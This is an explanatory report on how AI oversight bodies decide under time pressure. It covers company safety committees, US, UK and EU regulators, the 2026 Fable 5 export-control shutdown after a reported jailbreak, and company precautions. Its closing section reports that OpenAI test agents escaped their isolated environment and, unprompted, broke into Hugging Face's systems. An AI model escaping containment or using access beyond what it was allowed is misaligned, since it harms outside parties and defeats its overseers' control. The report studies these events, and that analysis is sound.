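# How oversight bodies decide about powerful AI systems when time is short and experts disagree

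## Who decides about powerful AI systems, and how long do they have?

An oversight body is a group formally tasked with approving, restricting, stopping or advising on an AI system. Some of these bodies sit inside the companies that build the systems, usually as a safety committee or a board committee. Others are part of government, including a testing institute in London, an office of the European Commission and several agencies in Washington. Most were set up in 2023 or later. Nearly all of their work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time.

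A single question before an oversight body may involve virology, software security and trade law, and the answer may be due within days. No member is an expert in all three, and specialists contradict one another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field and attributes it to the pace of technical change. Hardly anyone has observed AI oversight bodies working under these conditions, so most of the evidence on how well such groups decide comes from other fields, and how well it applies to AI is debatable.

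A decider can bind others to its choice, while an adviser can only inform or recommend. Titles don't reliably show who has which role, since a "safety board" may have no say over a release that a single officer can hold up by not signing.

The decision that makes the news is whether to release a model to the public. Well before that, a company has to decide whether to keep training a model that shows signs of dangerous ability, and whether its own staff may use the model while nobody outside can. It can also limit release, for instance to a short list of vetted customers. After release, someone may have to decide whether to withdraw the model, and after an incident, when training or service may restart. Some mistakes in these decisions are harder to undo than others. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make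 up the trained system) people have already downloaded.

Companies try to settle part of this beforehand by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger precautions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two. A model that reaches the "High" threshold could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold could open new pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place while still developing it. Safeguards are measures to keep a model from causing harm, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring or restricted access.

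Even when a company has set a threshold, somebody has to judge whether an ambiguous test result means the model has crossed it. Most companies define their thresholds with phrases like "meaningful uplift". OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is unusually exact. It is a full generation of model progress in a fifth of the time that it took in 2024, sustained for several months. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found no company with a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around those safeguards.

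The deciding body can make two kinds of error. It can let a dangerous system through, which is a missed hazard, or halt a safe one, which is a false stop. With the same evidence, any rule that makes stopping easier reduces missed hazards but increases false stops. Better evidence, or better use of it, can reduce both. A missed hazard may cause damage that everyone can see. But if a system stays off after a false stop, its use can't show that it was harmless, and the people who would have gained from it may not know what they missed. For this reason, and because a careless release can turn out fine, outcomes are an unreliable measure of decision quality, which is how well a body decided given what it could know at the time.

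### Inside the companies

OpenAI has the most elaborate arrangement on paper. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence on a model and recommends the level and type of safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, or decide without the group's participation. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, made the group responsible for maintaining a fast-track process for emergencies.

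The board's Safety and Security Committee is the body that can overrule OpenAI's leadership. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI made the committee independent, its chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and its other members were Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, they could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with their security concerns.

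When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its commercial business became a public benefit corporation under the formal control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the committee is now a committee of the Foundation's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained concessions before they agreed not to object. As a result, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), safety and security decisions now need the Foundation's approval, and the Foundation can stop a model from being released. The committee therefore makes decisions and has more power than its name suggests. Not For Private Gain is a campaign group that regards the restructuring as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, so it is unlikely to overstate the Foundation's powers.

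Its independence is more limited. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records Delaware's condition that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board. That minimum is low because the remaining directors may sit on both boards and so help to run the business whose product they might have to stop. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, but Fortune (2025) reported that he has "full observation rights" at the company's board meetings and access to what that board learns about safety decisions. The company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security, which Not For Private Gain (2026) ranks as the most important of the concessions.

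Senior management briefs the committee on major releases. If the committee hears of a problem the evening before a launch, it has the same legal power as it would have had a month earlier, but far less information on which to base a decision.

Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave the power to decide to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The officer's duties included "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions", as Stelling and colleagues quote the policy. The board, which approved changes to the policy, also received the reports, as did the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board whose trustees hold no shares in the company. Anthropic committed to sending the Trust each deployment decision and the report behind it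 before going ahead. The Trust therefore had an advisory role in individual releases, though it has long-term influence over the board because it elects some of the directors. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so some details of this arrangement may have changed.

Google DeepMind has internal review councils, but its published framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". The framework does not make clear whether those bodies decide or advise.

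Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. For a board-level risk committee, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. Stelling and colleagues credit three companies with board-level risk oversight, which is generous to Anthropic, because its framework designates no such committee. For an oversight body outside the board, Anthropic scored 75% for its Trust, Google DeepMind scored 10%, and the other ten companies scored 0%.

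The companies have fewer written procedures for emergencies, when time is short, than for ordinary launches. Ten of the twelve earned at least 50% for their go/no-go protocols, the written rules for who decides on development and deployment and on what grounds. Scores for incident escalation procedures varied much more. Nvidia scored 75%, largely for its commitment to regular safety drills, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere each scored 10% or less. Only G42, a company from Abu Dhabi, had a dedicated risk committee at management level. For drastic steps such as a pause in development, most frameworks use wording like "may consider" or "as appropriate" and don't specify who makes the final decision.

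These scores rate companies' documents. Stelling and colleagues concede that written commitments may not match practice, that they scored the presence of a commitment more than its quality, and that the scoring involves judgement. A company could have a vigilant committee that its framework never mentions. OpenAI's 90% reflects a power to intervene and does not measure anyone's readiness to use it.

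### Governments and their testing institutes

The central American text is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, uses a classified benchmark to help determine whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models can choose whether to give the government early access to them. Under Section 3, the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

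Under the order, the lead agencies consult the Secretary of Commerce. The Commerce Department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models before deployment on a voluntary basis, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. Tech Jack Solutions, a trade site, counts agreements with five laboratories and says they are separate from the order. As an adviser, CAISI can test a model and report on it, but the developer can release the model anyway.

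That description of the American system is accurate but, by October 2026, somewhat misleading, because companies find it hard to refuse an adviser that can call on binding powers held elsewhere in government. The Commerce Department administers export controls, which are binding, and in June the administration used them to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concludes that the scheme has become de facto licensing, "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of American politics, had argued much the same by late June. It also pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which appeared to be going to only a small set of US companies at the government's request. The order's wording supports the opposite view, as does *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier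 Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, which describes the United States as still "comparatively light-touch". But these lawyers wrote before the June intervention, and even then they warned that companies which stay out might find it harder to win government contracts or early access as trusted partners.

How the review works is largely secret. The White House completed the voluntary framework under the order in early August, but it was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the framework covers only closed models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Various officials conduct the review, with no single office in charge. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations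 called the secrecy "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). It also makes it hard for companies to know who can say no, and on what grounds. Officials at the August meeting did not let attendees photograph or scan the document, so the companies under review work partly from memory.

Two later American steps mainly added promises and staff rather than new powers. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate policy and report to him.

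The AI Security Institute in London tests frontier models before deployment, in cooperation with the leading developers. Levi and colleagues think it gives government a more institutionalised role than the American framework does, but participation is voluntary in both countries, and the institute's role is advisory.

The European Union is the exception because its AI Act is binding and carries penalties. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models, and a scientific panel alerts it to risks. (The United Nations also has a scientific panel, but it can only provide information.) Companies can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, and signatories must give the Office their safety frameworks. Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 allows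 it to fine a provider that does not comply. Of the public bodies here, the Commission has the most explicit legal means of taking a general-purpose model off the market on safety grounds. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these rules.

### The clocks

Some deadlines come from events. If a thief has copied a model, or a jailbreak is spreading online, the damage grows at a rate that no committee sets. The time to respond may also start running out some time before anyone looks at the problem. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* recounts how Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026, which was still news in October.

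Other deadlines, such as the American access period, exist because somebody chose them. A developer can give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. There is no minimum period. The developer also picks the date of the partner release, which may come well before the public sees the model.

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of the order on 21 May but refused hours beforehand. That draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* also reports the cut from 90 days to 30, and adds that an early unsigned draft would have made the vetting mandatory. Because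 the figure moved between 14, 30 and 90 days within weeks, it looks more like the product of bargaining than an estimate of how long a competent examination takes.

Officials have since encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, Axios reported. This makes sense because reviewers then test the version customers will get, and early versions can be misleading. But it also means reviewers find any problems shortly before launch, when changes to the model are most expensive.

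Statutes on incident reporting mix the two kinds of deadline, because an event starts the clock but a legislature chose how long it runs. Under California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice of July 2025 gives its signatories specific deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. They have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious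 cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

These rules set deadlines for reporting an incident, and none of them requires a company to decide what to do about the model by then. A developer can report on the second day and leave the system running while it investigates. The deadlines still affect the decision indirectly, since an authority that knows of an incident can start asking questions.

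The United States had no federal equivalent in autumn 2026. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) found in September that the August framework contains no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release. Clayton's task force is considering mandatory reporting. It has 120 days from 4 October, until the beginning of February 2027, to submit its recommendations.

The table sets the main bodies beside their powers and the time that typically binds them.

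| Body | Power | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Adviser to company leadership | Planned launch date |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Decider; can halt a release | Planned launch date, and how early management briefs it |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Deciders on training and deployment | Planned launch date |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (2025 policy) | Adviser on releases; elects some directors | The interval between decision and deployment |
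| Google DeepMind's review councils | Unclear from the published framework | Not public |
| US agencies under the June 2026 order | Advisers on release; the NSA director decides which models are covered | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| US Commerce Department and CAISI | The department can bind through export controls; CAISI advises | No fixed period for export controls; CAISI tests by agreement |
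| EU AI Office | Decider, through the Commission | First incident reports from Code signatories within 2 to 15 days |
| UK AI Security Institute | Adviser | Access before release, by agreement |

For oversight bodies inside companies, the usual deadline is a product launch. The company sets this date and can move it, though a delay can reduce revenue, break promises to customers and frustrate staff. Committee members may still see the date as unchangeable. A body that treats it as fixed has chosen, perhaps without noticing, to decide on whatever evidence exists by then.

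Competition is harder to classify. No single person sets its pace, and a company that waits may see a rival release something similar first. Stelling and colleagues found "marginal risk" clauses in the frameworks of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which let a company judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own model would add little risk, and it might then lower its requirements.

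This reasoning has some merit, because holding back a model does little for public safety if an equally dangerous one is already widely available. But each company can reason the same way about the others, so standards can fall across the industry without anyone deciding that they should. This also ties a company's timetable to that of its least careful rival. After a competitor's announcement, a committee that had a month to examine a model may find that its colleagues want an answer within days, even though the model has not changed.

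## What happened when the US government decided about Claude Fable 5 in a day?

In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5 roughly a day after hearing of a weakness in the model. Nolan noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that the US government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model that the public was already using. Reporters reconstructed much of that day from the accounts of people close to it. Most spoke anonymously, and many had a reason to blame the other side.

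Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. It made Fable 5 available to everyone, with much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block whatever looks like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

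### The call, the deadline and the letter

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic later claimed it had received explicit approval.

That week researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly informed the company, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

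On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who led the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also stressed his concern about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including other companies'. The contact may have been less accidental than it sounds, since another source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies, which Axios did not name, called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

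Officials then spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. At 1 p.m. Eastern time, according to a source at Anthropic, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued his case in a series of tense calls. Bracy, citing Politico in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, reports that Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were among the officials on the calls. Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

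Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could access either model. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both for all users.

### What the two sides dispute

Anthropic's side says the government had given no earlier sign that it saw a national security threat. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". These accounts could both be true if officials pressed for a fix all morning and set a deadline only when they lost patience. The letter also came almost three hours after the 90-minute deadline, so Anthropic had over four hours from the one o'clock call.

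Anthropic's response in that time is harder to establish. According to Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote on X that Amodei had said the jailbreak was not a serious risk and had refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic told Axios for *They screwed us* that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. In its statement that evening, Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model, which fits Sacks's claim that Amodei called the risk not serious.

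In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received only "verbal evidence" and that the letter contained no specifics. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter and also found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. But Amazon had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and by Friday evening the company had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. It had no confirmation that this report was the government's whole case. Officials thought that Amazon's findings were sufficient proof.

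The dispute over the jailbreak's severity is the most technical and has the most public evidence. Anthropic claimed on 12 June that the vulnerabilities were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. On 30 June it published a fuller comparison, in which weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but Amazon and the government also had the report and could have exposed a false claim fairly easily.

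Katie Moussouris, who heads the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. She is an outside expert, but Anthropic showed her the report.

She also signed an open letter that Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised that weekend. Bracy counted nearly 80 signatories, all cybersecurity executives and experts, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. In their view, the jailbreak had merely enabled a security review of code, and the order took the best tools from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind.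 They know the subject, but many have an interest of their own, different from Anthropic's, because they run or work for security firms and want access to such tools. The number of signatories is weaker evidence than it seems, because most presumably relied on someone else's reading of Amazon's report.

These comparisons cover only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, but officials had to worry about what someone else might get. One official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. If the same technique had worked on harder targets, where only a Mythos-class model succeeds, it would be little comfort that Haiku could repeat the easy demonstration. Anthropic denies that the technique exposed any ability unique to Mythos, but the public has only the company's word for this.

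The nearest thing to an official technical verdict is Anthropic's report that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old safeguards and the improved ones and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This doesn't settle the question, because the verdict favours Anthropic, which reports it without a date or method, and safeguards that are very strong overall can still have a hole in one place.

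The jailbreak may not have been the only motive. One person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. Some weeks earlier, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Other news accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which said the suspicion had no basis. The White House says it threatened export controls at that point, but Anthropic's side says the company cut the firm off promptly, without any such threat. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency was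 pushing for emergency controls even before Fable's release.

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This is weaker evidence for the Chinese-access story than it appears, because one of the regulations he invoked covers military intelligence users, so he would have needed such wording anyway. Whether to approve a longer customer list is also a separate question from how strong Fable's classifiers are. If officials had both in mind on the Friday but discussed only the jailbreak, Amodei was arguing about only one of their two concerns.

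### Who knew what, and what a day allowed

Amazon's researchers knew exactly what they had done to the model, but their finding reached the cabinet through a chief executive and then through Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. Neither man's job is to judge software exploits. Lutnick, who signed the order, had come to government from finance, as had Bessent. Cairncross was responsible for cybersecurity. Amodei understood the technology, but he had a new product to defend, so officials had reason to discount what he told them.

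Anthropic's security and safeguards specialists, including Logan Graham and Nicholas Carlini, were due to meet Commerce officials in person on Monday 15 June, three days after the order. A person close to the company told Reuters that technical staff had been meeting officials since Friday 12 June, so some may have spoken to the government before the letter went out. Bracy does not name CAISI among the participants, but that list is incomplete, and CAISI may have advised in the background.

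A day was enough for some useful checks. A government tester with Amazon's prompts could have run them on Fable 5 and three or four weaker models within hours. Anthropic evidently did something similar, since it announced the result on Friday night. The tester could also have checked whether the vulnerabilities were already public, then tried the technique on a few harder targets, which was the most important test for the government's case. Anthropic required Fable customers' data to be kept for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. It could at least have begun searching the three days of traffic since the release for signs that anyone else was using the method.

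Other questions would have taken far longer to answer. No one can show in a day that a model has no broader jailbreak, and Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find one. Tracing a suspected Chinese intrusion is also slow work for an intelligence service. But officials did not need those answers to decide what to do for the next 48 hours.

### Why a rule about nationality removed the model for everyone

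Americans could legally have kept using Fable 5, but export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). The rule therefore covered a Canadian programmer in Seattle as well as a bank in Paris, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect at once, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in his letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so the only safe way to comply was to switch the models off.

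Officials may not have minded, since they had asked for a withdrawal that morning. The most likely reason they used export controls, even though a jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, is that these were the binding power they had available. Trump's executive order of 2 June, issued ten days earlier, offered only voluntary review. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter amounted to the mandatory preclearance that the order had disclaimed.

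The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds, the regulation behind such notices and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used its power under that section before. Others pointed out that the regulations do not normally count it as an export when users reach a model over the internet and the software stays on the company's servers. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied within hours, so the letter's legal basis was not tested.

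The government could have started with the narrower rule it adopted two weeks later. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again without a licence. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* notes that the permission extended to those organisations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own. On 12 June, Anthropic already knew who its Glasswing partners were, so a similar list could have kept Mythos 5 running for at least the US defenders while Fable 5 was off.

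### Eighteen days offline

The talks in Washington had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. Mythos 5 partially returned on 26 June. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

The decision did real harm, though it is hard to quantify. Security teams lost access to the models at a time when they expected more AI-assisted attacks. British MP Al Carns claimed that British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Politicians in France and Britain took the episode as proof that their countries depended on technology Washington could cut off. Investors also worried, because the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI assume worldwide sales (Axios, *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the same administration, thought the administration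 had undermined its own programme for exporting American AI.

In return, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier, trained in consultation with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging than before. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, programmers face these extra interruptions for very little extra safety. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Some of these promises build on cooperation that predates the dispute, so they resulted only partly from the shutdown.

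### Judging the decision

Given what officials could learn on Friday 12 June, a stop of a few days to allow for testing was defensible. Anthropic had itself described the model's underlying abilities as dangerous, and a company with billions invested in Anthropic had reported a way past the safeguards. Anthropic could switch the model back on after a stop, but nobody could undo an attack. Anthropic stated that day that it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm, but officials could not count on that lasting.

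The order went much further than that. It applied "until further notice" and included no test whose result would end it. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users were vetted partners who didn't need a jailbreak. Nothing on the public record shows that anyone in government first tried Amazon's technique on another model, which was the decisive comparison and would have taken less than a day.

Anthropic's handling had a weakness too. The company may well have been right about the problem's severity, but it seems to have treated being right as a sufficient answer. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the affair. The source had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. A crude, temporary block on the kind of request Amazon had used would have annoyed programmers, but it would have given both sides a few days to run tests.

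The episode also changed the incentives for reporting jailbreaks. Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", and Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that laboratories might become less open with the government. Companies have also learned that they can harm a competitor by reporting a jailbreak to the government.

On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. They asked, among other things, who had carried out technical evaluations, whether other models had the same ability, when officials first contacted the developer, and what criteria would govern the return of access (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

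The fullest official account came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. S&P Global (2026) reported his testimony. He confirmed that the order had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none for this type of notice, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told Representative Pramila Jayapal, and he attributed the decision to the government's own evaluation of the risks. When she pressed him on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

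That answer would matter a great deal if CAISI had examined the jailbreak before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, but Kessler's reported testimony does not make the timing clear. He expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models. He told another member that, in the meantime, companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary scheme. In his reported answers, he did not say what a company would have to show to get such an order lifted.

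## How have AI companies decided about their own systems under pressure?

Companies make most decisions about frontier models themselves. In the best-known early case, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave Altman no notice and gave Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, almost none. By Monday, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave. Within five days, Altman was back and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had lost their seats.

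The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. It also criticized the directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The full review remains unpublished, and the board that commissioned it was formed under the deal that reinstated Altman.

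Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said they had kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he heard of it. They may well have been right, but secrecy also meant that nobody prepared the staff or the investors, whose cooperation the board needed by Monday. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last.

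### Acting on what a company cannot rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide what protections Claude Opus 4 needed before release. Its policy required a stronger set, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but after ruling it out for every earlier model, it could not do so for this one, and it activated the protections as a precaution.

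This reverses the burden of proof. Suppose one virologist thinks there is a 15% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and another thinks the chance is 60%. If the company must take precautions only once it has shown that the model crossed the threshold, someone has to decide which virologist is right or wait for better tests. If the company must take precautions unless it can show that the model is below the threshold, both estimates lead to the same action, and the virologists don't have to resolve their disagreement before the launch.

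The "cannot rule out" rule is tolerable because the precautions it triggers are fairly light. Opus 4 still went on sale, with filters aimed at weapons questions and tighter security around its weights. If the rule required a halt instead, companies would soon halt many models unnecessarily, because nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability.

The phrase is also vague. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attaches a probability to it, so a committee that is keen to launch can rule out a danger more easily than a cautious one would. The rule also binds a company only for as long as the company keeps it. In May 2025 Anthropic followed a policy it had written itself, and nine months later it replaced that policy.

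A company can also go further than its own rules require. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities, and gave it to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic explained in the model's system card (the technical report published with it) that its scaling policy had not required this. Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It had not held such a review before. A day is long enough to run tests already prepared, but too short to reveal behaviour that appears only after weeks of ordinary use.

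Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is otherwise hostile to him. The estimate is his own and makes the company look good, but four months is a long time in an industry where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

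### An intrusion that OpenAI did not notice

In May 2026 OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic, but the company understood what it was only in July, when it already had a much larger problem. In mid-July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their isolated environment and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

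Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it announced this the next day. Four days is reasonably quick for tracing an attack, but the tracing began only because Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion.

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times report. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no extra security followed. Other employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the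 daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. OpenAI's spokesman responded that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but needs to move faster.

The Times saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the warning was given. It is harder to know how much weight it deserved at the time, because large companies produce many warnings and reporters hear mainly about the ones that came true. But the executives' reported answer was about the schedule. If that is all they said, they treated a launch date they could have moved as fixed, rather than weighing the warning and finding it weak.

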